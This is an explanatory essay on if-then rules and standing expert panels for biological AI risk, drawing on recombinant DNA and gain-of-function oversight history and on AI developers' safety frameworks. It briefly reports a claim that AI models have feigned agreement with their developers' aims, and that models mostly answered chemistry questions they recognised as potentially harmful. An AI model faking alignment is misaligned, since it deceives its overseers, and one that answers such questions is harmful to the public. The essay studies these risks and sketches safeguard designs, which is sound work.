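# Expert panels that reassess biological AI risks and adjust safeguards by if-then rules

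## What the panel would do and who proposed it

Artificial intelligence already helps biologists with much of their work, including working out why an experiment failed and predicting the shape of a protein. It could also help someone make a biological weapon. Governments and AI developers have to decide how tightly to restrict AI systems, which change faster than rules usually do. One proposal is a standing panel of experts from several fields. The panel would specify in advance which developments should trigger a new risk assessment, watch for them, redo the assessment when one occurs, and then advise whether to tighten or relax the safeguards. A plan like this, which ties an action to an observable condition, is called an if-then strategy.

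Two kinds of AI model are relevant. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle many kinds of task, including biology, and mostly produce text. Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological features. Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security weaknesses before joining the research organisation RAND, makes a similar distinction in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). She separates chatbots and agents from tools that produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. But not all biological models produce sequences. AlphaFold, the best known, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence.

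A chatbot might let more people make a known weapon by giving would-be attackers the expert advice they lack, while a biological model might help a skilled person design a new one.

In both cases the quantity of interest is uplift, which the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), defines as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with an AI system's help, compared with what that person could do without it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a news report on a government-backed chemistry test, describes uplift as assistance beyond what the user already knows. By that standard, a chatbot that recites a textbook gives a beginner plenty of uplift, but it gives very little when the comparison is with a beginner who has the textbook and a search engine. A panel that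 set a threshold without specifying the baseline would end up arguing about whether a model had crossed it.

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. They can also put a model under managed access, offering it only to vetted users on stated conditions. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences and the customers. Those who run these safeguards can tighten or loosen them later. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can download them, strip out the refusal training and keep the copy for good.

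The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the institutions that advise the US government on science, explains that a biological design, unlike digital disinformation, cannot do harm directly. Somebody must first produce the agent, which takes a good deal of laboratory work. The report found that AI tools help most with ideas and design and do not necessarily make building and testing easier, although automated laboratories may change that. A large part of the risk therefore depends on things other than the AI model. A cheaper laboratory robot, or a DNA supplier that stops checking its orders, could matter more than the next AI release, and a panel made up only of AI specialists would be badly placed to notice either.

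### The cycle in four steps

Suppose the worry is that a chatbot could coach an untrained person through difficult laboratory work. The panel might proceed like this (the figures are invented for illustration).

1. **Set conditions.** The panel writes down a trigger condition: a chatbot can coach beginners through a hard but harmless laboratory task. It adds a threshold, say that half the beginners finish the task with the chatbot, when hardly any finish with the internet alone. It also notes which safeguards it would consider if a model got there.
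2. **Watch.** Developers, government testers and academic groups try the task with new models, and the panel collects the results.
3. **Reassess.** A model crosses the threshold. The panel now asks what the result means outside the test. Could the same beginners get the materials? Would a DNA supplier stop the order? Does the chatbot still help when the task is plainly dangerous?
4. **Adjust.** If the answers are bad, the panel advises the developer to keep detailed laboratory help for checked users. If DNA suppliers later close the gap that made the result alarming, the panel looks again and may advise lifting the restriction.

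When the threshold is crossed, the panel must reassess the risk, and a restriction follows only if the reassessment supports it. This prevents a misleading test from automatically shutting down useful research, but it also delays action and gives people a second opportunity to rationalize not acting. A reassessment can also start on a fixed date, which helps with slow changes that nobody thought to specify as triggers. The panel only advises, so an agency or a developer must still carry out its advice.

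### Where the idea comes from

In September 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a detailed early account of such rules. In their basic form, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections ready and must hold back release or further development until they are. Karnofsky credits the phrase "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the recommendation to an article in *Science* by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others.

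In 2023, Karnofsky helped develop the company policies that first used such commitments. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to read his case for company-led experiments with some care. He does not think those experiments are enough, though, because he expects voluntary commitments to fail under commercial pressure, and he wants regulation stricter than developers would choose for themselves.

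His second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), deals with the "if" in if-then rules. He defines a tripwire as an AI capability that could pose serious catastrophic risks and would therefore "trigger the need for strong, potentially costly risk mitigations". It is one kind of trigger condition; a new dataset or an event would be others. He wants a tripwire to rest on a plausible account of how harm would come about, to be something that might arrive fairly soon, and to be precise enough to guide the design of a test. The potential damage must be large, with either a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The mitigations must also be hard, because if an easy fix exists, developers should apply it now rather than wait for a trigger.

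Karnofsky's example concerns weapons advice. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give a college-educated person with no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should not even keep the model.

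Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, since the test would involve making one. Karnofsky would ideally compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have only search engines and textbooks, and he suggests approximating this with harmless stand-in tasks. Most tests when he wrote were much easier quizzes. These can show that a weak model is far from the tripwire, but they can't show how close a strong model is, because it passes them. He proposes leaving a margin, so that the duties begin when tests suggest a model is nearing the tripwire.

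If-then commitments are attractive partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can accept the same commitment, because the first group thinks it will soon produce strong safeguards and the second thinks it will require little more than some testing. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks along these lines. Karnofsky would have outside experts help propose tripwires and tests, but he does not propose a standing panel.

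In March 2025, the National Academies committee proposed a related idea specifically for biological AI models. Its Recommendation 2 calls for an if-then strategy to continuously evaluate both data and capabilities. If somebody collects a certain dataset, that would trigger monitoring for a certain capability; if the capability appears, that would trigger monitoring for a certain output. The committee's examples include data that link viral sequences to virulence or spread.

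The National Academies committee prefers conditions to predictions because biological AI models need large, well-curated datasets, which are slow and laborious to produce. AlphaFold, for example, depended on a public archive of about 200,000 protein structures that experimenters had already built up. A new dataset can therefore be an early sign of a new capability, before anybody has trained the model. A government that watches for datasets does not have to guess what AI will do in five years, or restrict research based on that guess. The sign is a rough one, however. The National Academies acknowledge that no method exists for working out how much data a given capability needs, so the committee can name the kind of dataset to watch for but not how large it has to be.

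Karnofsky and the committee both use the term "if-then", but for different responses. In Karnofsky's scheme, meeting the "if" condition leads to a restriction, while in the committee's examples it leads to closer attention, such as evaluation, monitoring or assessment. The committee also wants thresholds that trigger risk assessment and mitigation, but it doesn't specify what the mitigation would be. The panel's cycle combines the two approaches, starting with the committee's early warning and ending with safeguards similar to Karnofsky's.

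The committee addressed Recommendation 2 to the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department. It did not ask for a standing panel to run the strategy. A separately proposed Pathogen Data Board would have continuing duties.

A month before the committee reported, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held a workshop in Paris. NTI describes it as an official side event of the AI Action Summit, the governments' meeting on AI that February. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), published in September, reports the results. Participants wanted to move from broad scenarios to specific, measurable indicators, and they backed if-then hazard thresholds as a way to act in time even when the risk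 can't be fully quantified. They also asked for governance that updates safeguards as risks change, which leaves room to loosen them as well as tighten them.

According to RAND's own summary, about 25 experts from government, industry and research attended the workshop, and there was "strong support" for thresholds that tie concrete triggers to responses agreed beforehand. This is useful evidence that informed people found such thresholds sensible, but not that thresholds work, and 25 invited specialists are a small sample. The participants proposed eight actions, ranging from international standards to safe testing environments, but did not propose a standing panel.

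Nor is it among the priorities in a paper that comes partly from the same circle. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, collected proposed measures from earlier reports, judged each by its likely feasibility and impact, and picked out seven strategies:

- removing dangerous knowledge from models
- filtering what goes into and comes out of biological design tools
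- AI agents for biosecurity
- rewards for people who report safety flaws
- enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment
- better detection of outbreaks and better tracing of their source
- checking order metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis

All seven are measures a panel might recommend, but none is a method for deciding when to use them. The paper is best read as a list of options for the fourth step of the cycle. It does not support the claim that experts have ranked the panel itself as a priority. RAND researchers have since produced another list, an August 2026 report with nine mitigation strategies. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes the strategies as aimed at a range of actors who might use AI to make and release a weapon.

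The standing panel combines ideas from three sources. Karnofsky proposed the tripwire and the binding response it triggers, the National Academies proposed early warning from data and repeated assessment, and the Paris participants endorsed thresholds in biosecurity.

### What became of Recommendation 2

On 3 June 2025, within three months of the National Academies report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The tone changed, but the centre kept its testing work. The Commerce Department instructed it to develop evaluation methods and conduct assessments with other agencies, including the Department of Defense, which the committee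 had wanted to pair with the institute.

A second renaming followed in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely cause is an executive order by President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence" across the government, whose effects on the space agency NASA Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre will serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses the centre.)

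In May 2026 the centre expanded its testing through agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported. It is less clear who will direct this work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of 12 October 2026 that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, after coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

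NIST relaunched its AI consortium in 2026 with six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* says that this group will share insights on measurement and evaluation, a much narrower job than setting conditions for changing safeguards and acting when they are met. Outsiders may also struggle to follow the group's work, because NIST had not published records of the consortium's earlier meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

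The centre's partnership with Scale AI has produced DualChem, the chemistry test mentioned above. It has 600 questions, and Scale has tried it on roughly 30 leading models. FedScoop reports that accuracy was generally about 50 percent and reached 67 percent for the best models, and that models mostly answered even when they identified that a question could serve harmful ends. A test like this supplies the measurement a threshold needs, but somebody still has to set the score that triggers a review.

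It is unclear whether the centre or the Department of Defense has drawn up the conditions called for in Recommendation 2. Testing agreements and benchmarks would fit such a strategy but would also make sense without one. Defence work on the subject might never become public.

### Restrict now, or wait for harm

The if-then approach is a middle course between restricting risky models and data now, as a precaution, and restricting nothing until someone shows actual harm.

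The best argument for precaution is that some decisions can't be reversed. If a developer publishes the weights of a biological model and the model turns out to be dangerous a year later, the panel can find that its condition has been met and reassess the risk correctly, but nobody can recall the weights. Tests before release help only so far. Karnofsky himself accepts that evaluators will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability entirely, partly because later improvements can bring out capabilities that testers missed. When a mistake could lead to a pandemic, even a modest chance of error is a lot to accept. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* makes a milder case for precaution. It argues that evaluators should look first for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and should do so before deployment, while there is still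 time to add safeguards.

A second precautionary argument is that people get used to things that would once have alarmed them, and a panel that can revise its own thresholds is tempted to do the same. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, imagines the conditions that someone might have written for AI in 2020, such as a model that feigns agreement with its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done that or come close, and that companies have carried on. The example shows how easily people adjust, but it cannot show that a formal commitment would have failed, because nobody had signed those conditions and they had nothing to do with biology.

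One argument for waiting is that safeguards have already delayed legitimate research. The developers of AlphaFold 3 blocked its online service from designing certain viral sequences, and this stopped expert researchers who were working on an mpox vaccine. They got access after several weeks, the vaccine researcher Jason McLellan told the National Academies committee. Such a delay may be tolerable in a quiet year but would do serious harm in an outbreak. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, argues that without a clear account of the threat, nobody can say which tools need managed access, who should run it or whom to let in. It adds that the academic groups that build most of these tools could not afford it. EBRC's conclusion that managed access is probably the wrong measure for current tools is the best evidence for waiting,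 though it is a narrower claim than "wait for harm".

Waiting for proof of harm works tolerably well when the harm comes in small doses. Banks, for example, learn from early frauds and tighten their checks before the losses grow too large. Karnofsky similarly says that if-then commitments suit a few discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up through many minor incidents. An engineered pandemic is such a catastrophe, and the first convincing proof of harm could be the pandemic itself. The burdens that EBRC and the vaccine researchers describe are a strong argument for restricting little and lifting restrictions promptly, but a weak one for having no plan.

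*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post from the University of Virginia, cites those same drawbacks to argue for conditions over blanket restriction, on the ground that observable indicators are a better guide than speculation about future misuse. That seems right for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can add a safeguard soon after a bad result. The argument is much less convincing for open weights or a published dataset, because the panel could act only before release, on the basis of a warning sign. Karnofsky sees a case for barring the open release of any model that crosses his weapons tripwire, but he also thinks open models bring especially large benefits, and he does not settle the question.

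## What expert review of risky biology research has shown since 1975

Biologists and the US government have tried something like the panel's cycle in two long-running cases. In the first, scientists halted experiments that moved genes between species, resumed them under strict rules, and loosened the rules within a few years. In the second, the government paused funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, restored it, suspended it again, and finally banned it for the riskiest work. Nobody in either case wrote down measurable thresholds beforehand, which raises the question of whether a stated condition, new evidence, or politics led to each rule change.

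### Recombinant DNA: the pause and the first guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists assemble from different sources, typically by inserting a gene from one species into a bacterium. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, during the dispute over its safety. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the dispute began in 1971, when the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A microbiologist telephoned Berg to warn him that such genes could end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg accepted the concern and began asking colleagues for their views.

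By 1974 Berg was chairing a National Academy of Sciences committee on recombinant DNA. In a letter published in three leading journals, the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments "until the potential hazards of such recombinant DNA molecules have been better evaluated", or until somebody had developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. It also asked NIH to appoint an advisory body and called for an international conference. Talbot, an NIH official, quotes the letter in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983).

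The first restriction was a voluntary pause with a condition for lifting it. Nobody said what would count as "adequate", but scientists knew what kind of finding would end the pause.

The conference met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that it was held to review the science and discuss how to deal with the potential hazards. About 150 people from 15 countries attended, with journalists watching. They agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets. The important new idea was biological containment, which meant using microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This partly met the second half of the committee's condition, but the first half remained unmet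 because estimates of the hazards were still guesses.

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar closed. Its guidelines, which Fredrickson issued in June 1976, defined four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. They also defined three levels of biological containment, specified the combination required for each kind of experiment, and prohibited some experiments. At first, only researchers with NIH money had to follow the guidelines, but other federal agencies soon adopted them.

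*Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a government notice of the time, says that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed work under less strict conditions than the guidelines that replaced them. No experiment had demonstrated a hazard in the meantime. The committee was ranking risks that nobody had measured, and Fredrickson had political reasons to want firm rules quickly. His earlier account, *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, says that the voluntary agreements were losing influence over scientists and that some communities were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves.

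Cambridge, Massachusetts, went furthest. In 1976 its council called for a six-month halt to higher-containment work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents reviewed it. The members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under NIH's guidelines, with a few additions. This is only one town, but it counts against the assumption that lay reviewers always choose the most restrictive option.

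### How the committee relaxed the rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had lacked advice from infection experts, who better understood how unlikely the standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli* K-12, was to become an epidemic pathogen. In June 1977, such experts met at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

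That should have led to a prompt relaxation of the rules, but they hardly changed for two and a half years. NIH had promised in the 1976 guidelines to revise them frequently but set no procedure for doing so, which gave opponents an obvious objection. The advisory committee's draft revision appeared in September 1977. NIH then held a hearing and convened more specialists on viruses and plant diseases. It published a second draft in July 1978, took comments for 60 days and received 170 responses. The health department also held its own hearing. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject during 1977, by Talbot's count, but none reached the floor of either house.

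Opponents also went to court. Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and another suit sought to block an experiment intended to measure the risk. NIH won the second case in March 1978, but any panel that means to decide by evidence could face the same problem. People who distrust a technology may also distrust the tests that could show it is safe, and if they can stop the tests, the restriction stays by default.

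The revised guidelines came out in December 1978. They lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. New evidence led to the looser rules, but politics and procedure delayed them.

The revision also fixed the defect that had caused the delay. From then on, anyone could propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, where the committee discussed it in public and voted. A named official then made the final decision and published it. The committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to come from fields such as law, public health, the environment or professional ethics. Talbot reports that NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months.

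*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how NIH relaxed its rules. In January 1980, NIH lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, which about 80 percent of studies used, and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of sending details to NIH. It relaxed more requirements that November and exempted K-12 research from the guidelines in July 1981.

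By that point the committee had more evidence than the Falmouth consensus. NIH had drawn up a programme of risk-assessment experiments in 1979, and Talbot says these provided part of the scientific support for later changes. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had also produced millions of recombinant DNA clones in ordinary work, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Still, no one had announced in advance which results would justify relaxing which rules, and the committee decided what evidence was enough after it had seen the results.

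Some of the committee's own members disagreed. In December 1979 a Harvard microbiologist on the committee urged Fredrickson to reject the K-12 exemption. He argued that one of NIH's own studies, on a mouse virus, pointed towards risk, that supposedly disabled bacteria had survived in people better than predicted, and that nobody had tested whether genes could pass to the main bacteria of the human gut. He also complained about the quality of the committee's information. While it was considering a proposal on foot-and-mouth disease, he wrote, the experts who appeared before it never mentioned a recent outbreak near the one US institution that worked with the virus. The members learned of the outbreak from a lay colleague after they had voted.

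Berg, who had started the debate, supported relaxing the rules. In a letter to Fredrickson the same month, Berg (1979) recalled that the Asilomar scientists had expected their views of the risk to change with experience and had wanted the rules to change too. He doubted they would have raised the alarm as they did had they known that everyone would settle on such a safe strain. The later record supports Berg on K-12, but his opponent's complaint about the process was fair, because the committee was under heavy pressure from scientists tired of paperwork and was relaxing some rules before relevant tests were finished.

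In April 1981 two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. After months of counter-proposals, the committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Congress's technology advisers had meanwhile reached a similar middle position. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*, they judged the early fears of accidentally releasing new microbes largely ill-founded but thought work on pathogens still needed strict controls.

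The committee's role shrank much later, for administrative reasons. It had moved on to reviewing gene therapy trials, which the Food and Drug Administration also had to approve. NIH suggested abolishing the committee in 1996. In 2018 NIH proposed changing the committee's role and cutting reports that duplicated ones researchers already made elsewhere. In 2019 it ended the committee's review of gene therapy, renamed the committee, and gave it the broader job of advising on emerging biotechnologies. The guidelines are still in force, and local biosafety committees apply most of them.

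### The bird flu papers and the funding pause

The other case began in 2011, when two research teams reported that they had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not pass easily between them. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is uncontroversial, and the dispute concerns the small part that could make a dangerous pathogen worse.

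The government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. Flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, but it lasted about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 to support the other. Both appeared that year.

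The reversal was based partly on evidence. The revised papers described the viruses' behaviour more clearly, and the board heard that the findings could help health agencies recognise dangerous mutations in the wild. There were also practical pressures. No workable system existed for giving the missing details only to people who needed them, so the choice was between publishing in full and publishing very little. The board had no threshold to apply, because nobody had defined beforehand what would make a flu paper too dangerous to print. It was also reviewing finished experiments, after several years of funding decisions at which somebody could have asked the same question more easily.

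The government issued a policy on dual-use research in March 2012, as the board was meeting. It required federal agencies to look for projects that combined certain listed pathogens with certain kinds of experiment, and a companion policy in 2014 gave research institutions similar duties. The H5N1 affair had shown that rules for spotting risky work early were missing, and both policies supplied them.

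In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. A series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, involving anthrax, flu and forgotten smallpox samples, prompted the decision. The lapses had nothing to do with gain-of-function experiments, but they were evidence that good laboratories make mistakes, and they made inaction much harder to defend politically.

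Officials said the pause would end after a review of risks and benefits, followed by a new policy. In 2016 the advisory board proposed extra oversight for a small subset of studies that could produce pathogens with pandemic potential. In 2017 the White House science office published guidance, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing proposals for such studies before funding them. NIH lifted the pause that December. The stated condition had been met, but it did not require anyone to show that the experiments had become safer.

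### How the reviews worked in practice

The best account of what followed is *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit that Congress requested from the Government Accountability Office. It found that HHS agencies have procedures for assessing a pathogen, the proposed experiment and the precautions. An agency can refuse to fund the experiment if the risks cannot be reduced enough.

Between 2018 and July 2025, NIH referred only four projects to HHS for the top level of review. Researchers changed three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. The reviewers therefore did not simply approve the projects that reached them. For two of the four, they recommended changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but concluded that no safer method could answer the same question.

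An outsider can't easily tell whether four is a reassuring number. Very little research may be dangerous enough to qualify, or the screening may be missing proposals that do. Proposals may also drop out earlier, since an NIH committee lets researchers avoid a departmental review by modifying or removing the troublesome work. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms for identifying such proposals and publish more about who reviews them and how the reviewers apply the criteria. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

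NIH officials said that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins listed in the dual-use policies. HHS agencies reported the outcomes of their dual-use reviews to the White House in December 2024 but not to the public. Food and Drug Administration officials told GAO auditors that they didn't publish such figures because nobody required them to. Officials at two other agencies favoured releasing general statistics. HHS neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendation that it publish more.

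If HHS had published how many proposals it checked, what it changed, and why, both those who later called for a ban and those who opposed one could have based their arguments on that record.

### From oversight to a ban

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a single policy to replace the dual-use rules and the pandemic-pathogen rules. It followed the advisory board's call for broader oversight and years of argument over whether research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The day before the policy was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and giving the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. NIH suspended the affected projects that June.

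No new scientific finding explains the order. GAO found broad agreement that the research can be risky, but none of its sources identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from it. One of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another considered a laboratory accident possible. The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO's literature is too thin to settle either question, since seven of its eleven journal and book sources were commentaries. It does show that the evidence in 2025 was much the same as it had been for years. The government had changed, and so had the weight it gave to the suspicion about COVID-19.

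The replacement policy took over a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if serious harm to society could result. Research that only might fall into this category can still get funding after a review. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the likely consequences of the work. The new approach can cover organisms that nobody has made yet, which a list can't, but it leaves much more to judgement.

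NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as keeping a pledge that the agency's director made at his confirmation hearing. That fits a political explanation, but the ban may still be justified, since the argument for precaution applies to pathogens as well as to AI models. Infectious disease experts also make a serious case against the ban in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), warning that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

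The new review body resembles the standing panel in some ways. Its members are to cover fields from microbiology and medicine to cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. It should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 days in urgent cases, and it must report publicly every year. It can audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no concern.

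But it judges proposals one at a time and does not set or revise the definitions. The policy works as an if-then rule mainly for stopping research. If a project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientists must halt it at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The policy does not specify what finding would take a kind of experiment off the prohibited list. The science office must review the policy at least every four years, but there is no set test for lifting the ban. The condition for ending the 2025 suspension is again administrative, since it continues until agencies have issued their instructions and set up the reviews.

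### What a designer can take from the two cases

The recombinant DNA rules could be relaxed because there was a routine process for doing so. A scientist who thought a requirement excessive could propose a change, knew when the committee would consider it, and got a public decision with reasons. Under the pathogen policies, the large changes have come from the White House, and researchers have had to wait for them. Unsurprisingly, those changes have been rarer and more abrupt than changes to the recombinant DNA rules.

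Having several levels of containment also helped. The committee could move one class of experiment down a level, watch what happened, and then consider the next. A member with doubts could accept a small reduction more easily than the end of all restrictions. A funding ban has no intermediate levels, so every proposal to relax it becomes an argument about the whole ban.

Neither feature would have achieved much without experiments to measure the risk. NIH funded those experiments, and the committee could change its mind when results came in. The two sides of the debate over pathogen experiments still disagree on what evidence would count. A panel that restricts an AI model should therefore state at the same time which result would justify lifting the restriction, and find funding to test for it.

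Luck also played a part. K-12 turned out to be safe, and so many laboratories used it that experience accumulated fast. If n independent trials produce no accident, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that the accident rate is below roughly 3/n. A million trials without an accident put it below about 3 in a million. NIH's 200 to 300 dual-use projects a year add up to fewer than 2,000 between December 2017 and June 2024. Even if none of them had an accident, that would rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 650 per project. These figures are crude, because clones of one strain aren't independent trials and many of the NIH projects didn't make anything more dangerous. But they show why a good safety record could justify relaxing the rules for K-12 and would be much weaker evidence about the safety of an experiment that could start a pandemic.

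This is one of several ways the analogy with AI models fails. A finding about K-12 stayed true because the organism was essentially the same in 1981 as in 1977, but a finding about an AI model may not hold for its successor, or for the same model after somebody has given it new tools. The evidence for relaxing a safeguard can therefore go out of date, and several generations of models could appear during a revision as long as the first, which took two and a half years.

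The danger is also different. The recombinant DNA committee worried about accidents. When members considered adding a prohibition on biological weapons in June 1982, they decided that the existing international treaty was enough. With AI, the main concern is a person who wants to do harm. A determined attacker will look for the weakest safeguard, so a long period without incidents is less reassuring than it would be if the main risk were accidents. Nobody has built an AI equivalent of the weakened bacterium, a model that stops working if it leaves the building. For open weights, the H5N1 papers are a closer match than Asilomar, because released weights, like published papers, can't be withdrawn from everyone who has already seen them.

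Finally, NIH paid for much of the research, so it could make its rules a condition of funding, and many companies then followed them voluntarily. Private companies build the leading general-purpose models without such grants, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that no federal legislation gives regulators broad authority over AI. The July 2026 policy doesn't fill this gap, because it covers purely computational research only if a foreign country or organisation of concern takes part. It does cover plans, based on computer modelling, to make a dangerous organism. For other work combining AI and biology, the White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy names no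 development that would require the group to do more than monitor.

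## What AI developers' own if-then frameworks have shown

AI developers have written more specific rules than the government has. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes dangerous biological capabilities a model might reach and the safeguards the company would then apply. The companies wrote the first versions voluntarily, though laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them, as GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since 2025, all three have had models near or past a biological threshold, so there is now a record of how they responded.

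### How a company framework works

A framework has four parts: a capability threshold, an evaluation of whether a model has reached it, a required safeguard, and someone with the authority to decide.

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from spring 2025, shows the basic logic most clearly. Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. If the model had crossed one, Anthropic first had to apply stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stronger ones.

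ASL-3 includes defences against misuse and controls that make the model's weights harder to steal. In its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) describes the planned defences against misuse as layered. Vetted customers with a good reason can get looser settings. For everyone else, separate AI models called classifiers check the question and score the answer while the main model is still writing it. Slower checks review conversations afterwards, and staff block any new way of getting past the filters.

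Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but in late October it was still applying the April 2025 version to new models (Help Net Security, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*). In May, OpenAI (2026) had also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* summarises how the company approves a release, and Google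 DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the harm it looks for.

| Company | Biological threshold | What should follow | Who decides |
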